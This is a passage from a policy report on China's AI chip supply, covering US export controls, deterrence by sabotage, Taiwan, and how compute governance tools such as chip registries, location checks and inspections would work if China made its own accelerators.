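Wide adoption still takes a lot of compute. Suppose 100 million workers each use 200,000 tokens a day. If an Ascend 950DT averages 30% of MiniMax's figure, it could serve about 200 workers, so serving all 100 million would take about 500,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026. If workers used agents that needed ten times as many tokens, it would take about 5 million chips.

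If Ding is right, the most valuable Chinese chip advance would be producing cheap, reliable inference chips in large numbers, even if they were several years behind Nvidia's. Training engineers and adapting software might help China even more. Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026) that winning the AI race doesn't guarantee economic or military benefits unless a country knows how it will use its lead.

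Whether an early lead in AI matters more than using it well depends on how quickly AI progresses. If AI takes over its own research within a few years, an early lead could outweigh decades of gradual adoption. If progress is slower, rivals will have time to copy the leading models, and the country that uses them best will gain more than the one that built them first.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

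In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to threaten or sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems likely to give that rival overwhelming power. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutually assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, it would involve disabling the project before it succeeded. A country might start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb a data centre only as a last resort.

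The threat is credible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide or bury easily, and their supply chains are fragile. If China made its own accelerators, the threat would be weaker because China would have replacements that foreign suppliers couldn't cut off.

A Chinese frontier cluster built with Huawei's current chips is easier to find than one built with Nvidia's because it needs a bigger building and more electricity. At two kilowatts a chip, including cooling, an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 accelerators would draw 16 megawatts. Matching its peak 8-bit speed would take 470 Nvidia Rubins, which would draw about 1.2 megawatts. A breakthrough in efficiency would make Chinese clusters harder to find. If new chips needed a hundredth of the energy, a 100-megawatt project would fit into a one-megawatt site that looked like an ordinary office building.

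*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better hardware, better algorithms and training spread over many sites could eventually remove the need for big data centres. It also warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks, only missiles could stop them, and a missile strike could lead to nuclear war.

Critics at the think tank RAND object that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that stops its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a rival away from the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research. This is plausible if each side can see what the other is doing, but efficient, easily hidden Chinese chips would make that much harder.

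### When a false breakthrough has real effects

Governments have to act before they know whether a claim is true. A simple rule is to act when

probability that the claim is true × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

If a defensive programme costs $1 billion and could prevent a $100 billion loss, a government should pay for it when it thinks a report about a Chinese chip has more than a 1% chance of being true. An exaggerated report can therefore change policy even when most officials doubt it.

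In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". The United States was already expanding its own forces by the time satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles.

AI shows signs of the same pattern. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, from the American think tank AEI, discusses a Chinese model that "may be able" to match Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity and was "reportedly" trained on Chinese chips. Based on these uncertain claims, the paper suggests that controls on American chips may not solve the problem. But even Kimi K3, released a month later, trailed the best American models at hacking.

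A false belief about Chinese chips is more dangerous when it could lead to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone can cause fear. If American officials believed that China had a chip 1,000 times as efficient as Nvidia's, they might suspect that even small Chinese computing sites were frontier AI projects. Chinese leaders who believed the same story could overestimate their strength and take more risks.

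### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Some analysts call this a "silicon shield", because a war would cut both China and the United States off from chips they need. If China could make these chips itself, it would have less to lose from a war.

More Chinese compute may affect Beijing's decision about attacking Taiwan less than it seems. American rules already bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so a war would mainly cut China off from other chips, along with foreign memory and parts for its own factories. Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are mostly political and much older than the AI industry. Capturing TSMC's factories would be of limited use, because they can't run for long without foreign machines, materials and engineers.

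Competitive Chinese chips could weaken one motive for war. Without them, Chinese leaders might come to believe that chips from Taiwan were giving the United States a permanent lead, and see that as a reason to stop the supply.

A war would hurt American chip production far more than Chinese production. If it stopped all chipmaking in Taiwan and Nvidia could make only a tenth of its present output elsewhere, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in annual production would fall from 26-fold to 2.6-fold. If Huawei also lost access to foreign memory chips and could make only 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, Nvidia's lead would be 4.6-fold. The United States would still have about seven times as much installed compute as China at first, but it would struggle to replace and expand it.

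The United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan because it depends on the island's chips. That reason will weaken as TSMC and its rivals build more factories in the United States, though America's military position in Asia and its promises to allies will still be reasons to defend the island. The riskiest period may come if China learns to manage without Taiwan's chips while the United States still depends on them, because a blockade would then do relatively little harm to China but threaten the main source of America's lead in compute.

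## What do Chinese chip advances mean for export controls?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of fast AI accelerators and of the machines for making advanced chips. It extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024 and to Chinese access to rented chips in other countries in November 2026. These export controls cover things that China can't yet make well or in large numbers, so a Chinese advance weakens a control only if it replaces what that control restricts.

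Limits on chip sales don't affect chips made in China, and limits on advanced chipmaking machines do little to stop devices made in old factories, such as Peking University's 40 nm analogue cells. But the controls on machines and memory still limit production of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which will matter far more than analogue chips for the next few years.

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
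|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China the H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Changed the formula to cover the H800 | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted HBM and more tools | Huawei lived off stockpiled memory |
| April to August 2025 | Required licences for the H20, then agreed to grant them for 15% of the revenue | Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it |
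| January 2026 | Agreed to consider licences for the more powerful H200 | Nvidia resumed sales of strong chips |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access | Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the data links between its chips but kept their computing speed. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips the 2022 rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

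The 2024 rules covered more than finished chips. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, they aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its efforts to build its own chip industry.

President Trump relaxed the chip limits after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials review applications to sell H200s or similar chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. The seller must show that the exports won't delay American orders. For each product, the total computing power it sends to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that sending the chips through the United States allowed the government to collect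 a 25% tariff.

The arrangement lasted less than a year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Commerce Department had released the remote-access rule a day earlier, and Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before.

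More restrictions may follow. According to Tao, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Huang was due to testify to House and Senate committees in the first week of December.

### How the rules score a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

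A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Data sheets count it as two operations, so the first two terms together are just the advertised speed. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its score is almost the same. When the formats give different scores, the rule uses the highest. It also excludes the higher "sparse" speeds listed on data sheets.

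The second measure is performance density, or TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H200's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. Without this test, a company could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones that each stayed below the limit.

The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The Bureau kept these thresholds when it revised this part of the rules in January 2025.

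Nvidia's H20 shows how close a chip can come to these limits without crossing them. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 narrowly keep it out of the second tier under both tests. To keep the density low, Nvidia used a full-size die and left most of its computing power unavailable.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4 |
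| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| *Limit for case-by-case review since January 2026* | *21,000* | *6.5* |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (due early 2027) | About 31,000 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 19.2 |

The 4,800 threshold is just below the score of the A100, Nvidia's best chip when it launched in 2020. The 2023 formula ignores memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip can generate text. The H20 matches the bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT, so it was more useful than its score indicates. The January 2026 rule also limits bandwidth.

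If Huawei's figures for the 960DT hold up, China will soon make a chip that is better than the H200 on both measures, but it still won't have many of them. For chips of this class, the cap on how many Nvidia can sell will then matter more than the limit on each chip's performance.

### How would an analogue solver score?

The 2023 rule lists "in-memory processors", GPUs and other accelerators among the chips it can cover. But a chip must also have at least one "digital processing unit" to qualify, and Peking University's solver does its main calculation with analogue currents. The entry for complete computers includes analogue ones, but only if they contain a chip that itself exceeds the limit.

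The formula also fits the solver poorly, because it counts multiply-accumulates, while the solver finds its answer when a circuit settles. If an analogue chip solved 128 equations with 128 unknowns in 100 nanoseconds, to 24-bit precision, using a grid of 3-bit cells, its score would depend on what officials decided to count. Anatrix hasn't published enough about its AX100 to show whether it can match this hypothetical chip.

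| What officials count | Calculation | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Digital units only | No digital arithmetic | 0 |
| One multiplication per cell | 2 × 0.16 × 3 | About 1 |
| The work a digital chip would need | 2 × 7 × 24 | About 336 |

Even by the most generous count, a manufacturer would need to put 15 of these solvers on a chip to reach the 4,800 threshold. The density test wouldn't cover a 40 nm chip, because it counts only the area of dies with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. A 40 nm chip has no such transistors, so its applicable area is zero and its density is undefined.

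The formula can also overstate a specialised chip's power. Tsinghua University's optical chip ACCEL, which sorts photographs into three classes, has a claimed speed of 4,600 trillion operations a second. If each operation counted as 8-bit, ACCEL would score 36,800, more than twice the H200's score.

Officials could fix this by scoring unusual chips on standard AI tasks, but a score matters only when a chip, or the technology for making it, has to cross a border where American rules apply. A Chinese company can design an analogue chip, have it made on SMIC's 40 nm process and sell it to a Chinese customer regardless of the chip's score. The United States can still make foreign sales harder. In May 2025, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break its rules, because the company had probably used American technology without permission.

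### Closing the rental route

Chinese developers that can't import chips may be able to rent them abroad. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly this way, so the remote-access rule could affect leading Chinese models sooner than any advance in Chinese hardware would.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls advanced chips rather than their rental. Anyone exporting or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will give a company with a Chinese parent access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer later. Online retailers and social media companies can still rent chips for recommending products and posts.

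Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which works out as follows:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 / 140,000 ≈ 86 Rubins

A single Nvidia rack holds 72 Rubins, so the threshold is just over one rack. 758 H200s running at 18% of their 16-bit peak would take over 20 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a Chinese company can't train a frontier model without exceeding the threshold.

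Running finished models is harder to restrict. The rule counts chips in different data centres together only if the sites are linked and work as one system. Copies of a model don't need to communicate, so a company could rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below the limit at every one. Enforcement also depends on data centres finding out who owns their customers.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, though American companies that report their shipments are exempt. CNBC, cited by Tao, reported that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to stop distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027.

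### What if there had been no controls?

Without export controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have far more AI compute. China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the 2023 export rule. If Chinese customers had been able to buy even a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have received the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, about twice what all Chinese chipmakers are expected to produce. Many of these chips would otherwise have gone to American customers, because Nvidia can't make enough for everyone.

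The memory controls may have had a similarly large effect. If 35% of SMIC's dies worked, it could supply Huawei with enough for about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year, after packaging losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 880,000 in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of memory. High-bandwidth memory is scarce everywhere, so Huawei might have had trouble buying it even without the controls. And if only a tenth of SMIC's dies work, dies would also be scarce, and better access to memory would make little difference.

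The controls have done much less to hold back Chinese models, which were only about three to eight months behind for most of 2026. Chinese developers rented chips abroad, bought weakened Nvidia chips legally, used smuggled ones and found ways to train with less compute. The chip shortage may have led them to find some of those training methods sooner, but with more chips they could also have run more experiments, so the controls are unlikely to have helped Chinese AI overall.

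China would probably have tried to replace American chips even without the first controls on AI chips in 2022, though the controls made the effort more urgent. Its government had set ambitious targets for chip production in 2015, and Washington had cut Huawei off from TSMC by 2020.

### Would more sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for years that America should sell chips to China. Every Chinese developer who uses Nvidia's chips also uses its software, CUDA, and has less reason to help improve Huawei's. The sales pay for Nvidia's research, and Washington keeps the option of cutting China off after it has come to rely on the chips. Technopolis News quotes Huang as saying in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

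Chinese developers' behaviour somewhat supports this argument. They seem to prefer Nvidia chips when they have a choice, especially for training. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train R2 on Ascend chips, and Moonshot went abroad to get Nvidia chips.

But selling chips to China wouldn't reduce Huawei's output much at present, because Huawei can already sell everything it makes. H200s sold there would mostly add to the Ascends in use. At an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter would be 80,000 chips. Huawei's output averages 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, so those sales would have added over a third to what Huawei supplied.

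Beijing can also prevent dependence by limiting purchases. It discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in November 2025 Reuters reported that it had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. American policy reversals have had the same effect, because companies that depend on Nvidia now have to plan for the next one. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Tao that companies planning to run models on H200s would have to reconsider, and that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

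The case for selling Nvidia chips to China would be stronger if Huawei had more chips than it could sell, because Nvidia could then take customers, revenue and software developers from it. Huawei may have such a surplus later in the decade if China solves its memory shortage, but by then Chinese buyers may need Nvidia less.

### Do controls create their own competitors?

Critics say the controls give Chinese suppliers a protected market. A chipmaker that would once have bought the best foreign machine now has to use a Chinese one, report its faults and pay for improvements. They argue that as Chinese engineers learn to do without American products, the United States loses sales and control.

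Good evidence supports part of this. Chinese companies are taking over their home market for accelerators, Huawei has opened its software to outside programmers, and SMIC has tested a Chinese lithography machine. Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Tao that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many of the tasks companies wanted the H200 for.

Chinese chipmakers can gain share in their home market without China catching up in computing power. If Nvidia's sales there fall to zero, they will have the whole market even if their output stays the same. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia through 2027, despite its protected home market. More customers can't help Huawei make more chips in 2026 while it is short of memory.

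In the longer run, guaranteed demand could help Chinese suppliers a great deal. CXMT can invest in HBM knowing that Huawei will buy all it can make, and Chinese toolmakers can expect orders even for inferior machines. The risk is therefore greatest for controls on products that Chinese companies can learn to make within a few years. It is smaller for EUV machines, because the United States and its allies had never let China buy any, and China wanted its own long before it could hope to build one.

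### How much time do they buy?

Supporters' best argument for export controls is that delaying China is valuable if AI is advancing quickly, because American companies can use the time to develop better models and safeguards. Few supporters claim that the controls can hold China back forever.

Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei will produce only slightly more computing power in 2028 than it did in 2026 with the help of foreign memory. If the forecasts are right, losing foreign memory will delay Huawei's growth by about two years. World sales of AI compute would grow more than sixfold in that time if they kept doubling every nine months.

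The delay would have been longer if the controls had come as a surprise. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the limits took effect, and Huawei's estimated share was enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs. The Bureau knew of this danger, having written in 2023 that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

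Delaying Chinese hardware through export controls is of little use if China catches up before the extra time becomes useful. If AI takes over most AI research by 2029, a two-year delay could be very important. If progress is slower, China will have time to build its own supply chain and may become harder to pressure than before.

### Where tighter controls could help

Supporters of tighter controls have a strong argument for concentrating on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Limits on production affect everything a factory makes, not just the chips covered by a ban. There are also fewer sellers to watch, mainly ASML, a few other toolmakers and the three large makers of HBM.

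Stopping HBM smuggling would have a noticeable effect. In Epoch AI's speculative scenario, accelerators made with smuggled HBM are equivalent to about 160,000 H100s in 2026, or 18% of Huawei's output. Restricting the tools for making HBM could have a larger effect in later years, when CXMT plans to expand production rapidly.

Finished chips are also worth protecting from smugglers, but it is uncertain how many are smuggled. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would equal about 16% of Huawei's expected output in 2026. Chips worth $3 billion may have reached China through Malaysia, which would be about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

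Smugglers therefore seem to have moved enough chips to supply a few large clusters, but far fewer than China would buy in an open market. Inspectors have little chance of stopping small purchases, and Chinese universities and military suppliers often want only a few dozen chips, which a network of small dealers can provide. Controls are better at preventing a company from assembling 100,000 chips than at stopping a military laboratory from getting 16.

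Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, can also supply restricted chips to China by accident. Taiwan's TSMC did this when it produced millions of dies that ended up with Huawei. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. The November 2026 rule leaves designers in China and some other countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster.

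Tighter limits on chipmaking machines need support from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose sales. If ASML stopped servicing the machines it had already sold, SMIC's output would probably fall gradually as parts wore out, but Chinese toolmakers would gain customers.

China can also retaliate. A day after the United States announced the memory and tool controls in December 2024, Beijing banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, then suspended them after Trump and Xi met. Its response to the remote-access rule has been milder so far. The Commerce Ministry said that it firmly opposed the rule and that the rule disrupted global supply chains.

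These threats limit how far Washington can tighten export controls in practice. The evidence about output suggests that it would lose least by allowing some sales of older chips and most by lifting the controls on memory and chipmaking machines. That ranking might change if China's memory makers met their targets.

### Which advance would weaken which control?

| Chinese advance | Control it would weaken | What would still hold China back |
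|---|---|---|
| HBM in large quantities | Limits on memory sales | SMIC's yield and density |
| Reliable DUV machines | Limits on buying and servicing foreign DUV machines | Low density without EUV |
| Working EUV machines | The ban on EUV sales | Several years of raising yield, and memory |
| LogicFolding in Ascend chips | The ban on EUV sales, in part | More silicon per chip, and memory |
| Dense, durable memory of Fudan's type | Limits on HBM and on the tools for making it | The supply of processors |
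| Many more Ascends, with good software | Limits on chip sales and remote access | Slower chips than Nvidia's |
| Analogue or optical chips that can run large models | Nearly all of them, if the chips use old processes | Software, and the time needed to increase production |

The advances near the top of the table are less spectacular than a chip 1,000 times faster than Nvidia's, but they are much closer to affecting the supply of AI compute. Chinese companies already produce HBM and only need to make more of it and improve it. If they do, SMIC's next shortage would become more important, so controls on DUV machines and their parts would matter more and controls on memory would matter less.

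A Chinese chip breakthrough may make some export controls more useful. LogicFolding, for example, helps Huawei do without EUV, but each stacked chip needs more silicon. Huawei would therefore need more wafers, and so more of the DUV machines and spare parts that the allies can still withhold.

The case in the last row would be the hardest for Washington. China already has many factories that can make 40 nm chips, and foreign companies rely on them for cars and household appliances. Restricting parts for those factories would do widespread damage and might not stop production. American rules also exempt published research, and the key research here is Chinese. If analogue chips ever run large models well, the United States will have little left to withhold except any conventional processors and memory that those chips still need. No current device can do this, and turning one into a working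 AI system would probably take at least five years, so officials should see products on sale well before the controls lose their effect.

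## Can AI still be governed through compute if China makes its own chips?

Export controls are one kind of compute governance, which means monitoring or limiting AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Governments could also keep a registry of chips, agree on limits and inspect one another's data centres, or require companies to report large training runs. As long as the United States and its allies supply nearly all advanced AI chips, they can impose some of these rules on the rest of the world.

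Export controls will lose much of their power if China makes its own accelerators in quantity. But Chinese accelerators would still be physical objects in large, hot buildings, so Washington and Beijing could count and inspect them if both agreed to. Analogue or optical chips that could train large models would be harder to govern. They might fit into buildings too small to notice, and limits stated in FLOP would be hard to apply to them.

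### Four properties of AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable, owners can exclude others from using their chips, regulators can measure computing power, and only a few companies make the chips.

Detecting data centres depends mostly on their power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to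 find smaller sites, but a country that deliberately hid its chips might conceal well over 10,000.

Huawei's chips use more power for the same work, so for now Chinese clusters are easier to find than American ones. But an analogue chip that needed a hundredth of an H100's energy would cut the 10-megawatt site's power use to that of one container.

Withholding chips would still work as a way to govern AI, but Beijing would decide who could buy Chinese ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries whose AI regulation met international standards could import the best chips. Countries would have less reason to meet those standards if Huawei sold them accelerators anyway. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips gave it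 a stronger incentive to build a separate supply chain.

Regulators could count Chinese chips as easily as American ones if they had access to the factories, but without it they have to guess. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By contrast, estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

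The supply of AI chips would also remain concentrated. Belfield notes that each of the goods covered by international nuclear export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Adding one Chinese company at each of those steps would still leave fewer manufacturers than there are for any of the nuclear goods. China's supply chain also depends on a few companies, such as SMIC and CXMT, which Beijing could monitor closely.

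Analogue and optical chips most threaten this last property, the concentration of the supply chain, because many more factories could make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nm in 2023, but Peking University's analogue cells need only a 40 nm process. Sastry and colleagues called optical computing "mostly speculative" and expected brain-inspired chips to need the silicon supply chain in the short term. The second point is less reassuring than it sounds, because production of older silicon chips is not concentrated.

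### What should a limit measure?

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Proposed international agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit.

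A low compute limit is hard to enforce because a cluster can reach it quickly. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 18 to 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would take ten months to nearly two years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only three to seven days to perform 10^24. The MIRI draft therefore requires owners to report any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

Analogue chips make a limit on training compute ambiguous, as they do the scores in export rules, because regulators would have to decide how many digital operations each analogue calculation counts as. The two published counts for the optical chip ACCEL differ 15-fold. With a gap that large, a training run counted as 10^26 FLOP by one method could be counted as 6.6 × 10^24 by another, which is below the EU's threshold.

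Regulators could avoid much of this problem by estimating training compute from the model and its data, regardless of the hardware. The rule of thumb for pretraining is 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on either a GPU or an analogue chip. But developers would have to report their parameter and token counts honestly. The formula would also be misleading if new hardware made a different training method practical, such as one that inverts large matrices and needs far fewer tokens.

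The alternatives have problems of their own.

| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used | Inspectors can meter it from outside the building | A limit of 70 gigawatt-hours would allow about 10^26 FLOP on H100s, but 10^28 on a chip 100 times as efficient |
| Chip area | Factories can count wafers | Speed per square millimetre varies widely, and inspectors would have to count every layer of a stacked chip |
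| Memory capacity | Any chip needs somewhere to store a model's weights | Ordinary servers also have a lot of memory |
| Data-centre size | Satellites can see large sites | Efficient chips need less space, and developers can split training among sites |
| Measured capability | The same test works for any hardware | Developers can test a model only after training has begun, and tests can miss unknown dangers |

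A FLOP limit based on the digital equivalent is probably the best starting point, with capability tests to correct it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests adjusting a limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than earlier models needed. Regulators could make the same adjustment for new hardware. If models trained on analogue chips reached the usual scores with a tenth of the counted FLOP, each of those FLOP could count as ten.

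### Which tools need the chipmaker's help?

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 tools for monitoring compute or enforcing limits. The ratings don't systematically cover optical or brain-inspired chips. The table shows some of the main tools and whether each would need Huawei's help to work on Ascend chips.

| Tool | Readiness | Chipmaker's help |
|---|---|---|
| Usage reports from cloud companies | Ready now | Not needed |
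| Power monitoring | Ready now for large sites | Not needed |
| Physical inspections | Ready now | Not needed |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Needed to identify each chip |
| Location checks | Near-term, using software | Needed for a secure key in each chip |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Needed |
| Remote off-switch | Needs research | Needed |
| Training runs that start only when several governments approve | Speculative | Needed |

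A registry would record each chip from the factory to the data centre, so that inspectors could notice if one disappeared. Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question and times the reply:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, so it can't be in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check chips' locations this way for under $1 million over several years. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

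Neither country is likely to trust such features in the other's chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Washington would have similar doubts about a location check that Huawei designed.

The more ambitious features may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. If work began now, the process would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. By about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, or about 2036 in the optimistic one, the United States and its allies would have lost the leverage to require the features. Even if the features arrived in time, putting them in Nvidia's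 chips would not help monitor Huawei's.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, data centres could log their work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the logged jobs were false, rerunning 300 random jobs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. This would work for Ascends as well as for Nvidia GPUs. It would work less well for analogue chips, because noise and drift change their results slightly each time. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, which could conceal cheating.

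Inspectors could also limit the data rate of the cables leaving each group of chips. A group running a model sends out only text, while groups training a model together must exchange huge numbers of parameter updates. At the speed MiniMax reports for its M4 model, 128 Ascend 950DTs would produce less than a megabyte of text per second. With a limit of 8 megabytes per second, sending one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model would take about three days.

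Developers can compress updates and exchange them less often, so the limit might have to fall over time. INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. Compressing the trillion-parameter updates 100-fold would cut the time needed to send them from three days to about 42 minutes, close to INTELLECT-1's interval.

### Losing control, or gaining a partner?

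A second source of chips would clearly reduce Washington's power. Washington could no longer require a safety feature worldwide by ordering Nvidia to include it, because customers who objected could buy from Huawei. Threatening to cut a country off from chips would also achieve less.

But China was unlikely to accept an agreement that relied on American control of its data centres. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote off-switches because they would give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, power over everyone else. If China made its own chips, it could keep its own registry and open its factories to foreign inspectors without depending on American hardware. It could also offer to limit its own production in return for limits on Nvidia's.

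Chinese success might even make Washington more willing to negotiate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, and that an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint because it could end in a lasting monopoly. If the American government no longer expected to win by withholding chips, it would have more reason to accept limits.

Both sides would need inspections, because China would have at least as much to fear from hidden American chips as the US would from hidden Chinese ones. If Huawei left 5% of its estimated 2026 output off the registry, the missing chips would be equivalent to 44,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in two to five months. If Nvidia left off the same share, the missing chips would be equivalent to 1.15 million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output.

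International inspectors already work in China's civil nuclear industry. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this as a precedent for inspecting chip factories, even though China's nuclear regulators are not independent of the Communist Party. Chip factories may be harder to inspect because a visit to one of SMIC's could reveal its yield, processes and foreign suppliers, and American officials could use that information to tighten export controls. Beijing would probably want those controls relaxed before it let inspectors in.

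### What China has said so far

China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI, but they have announced nothing about counting chips. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement doesn't mention chips or inspections. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

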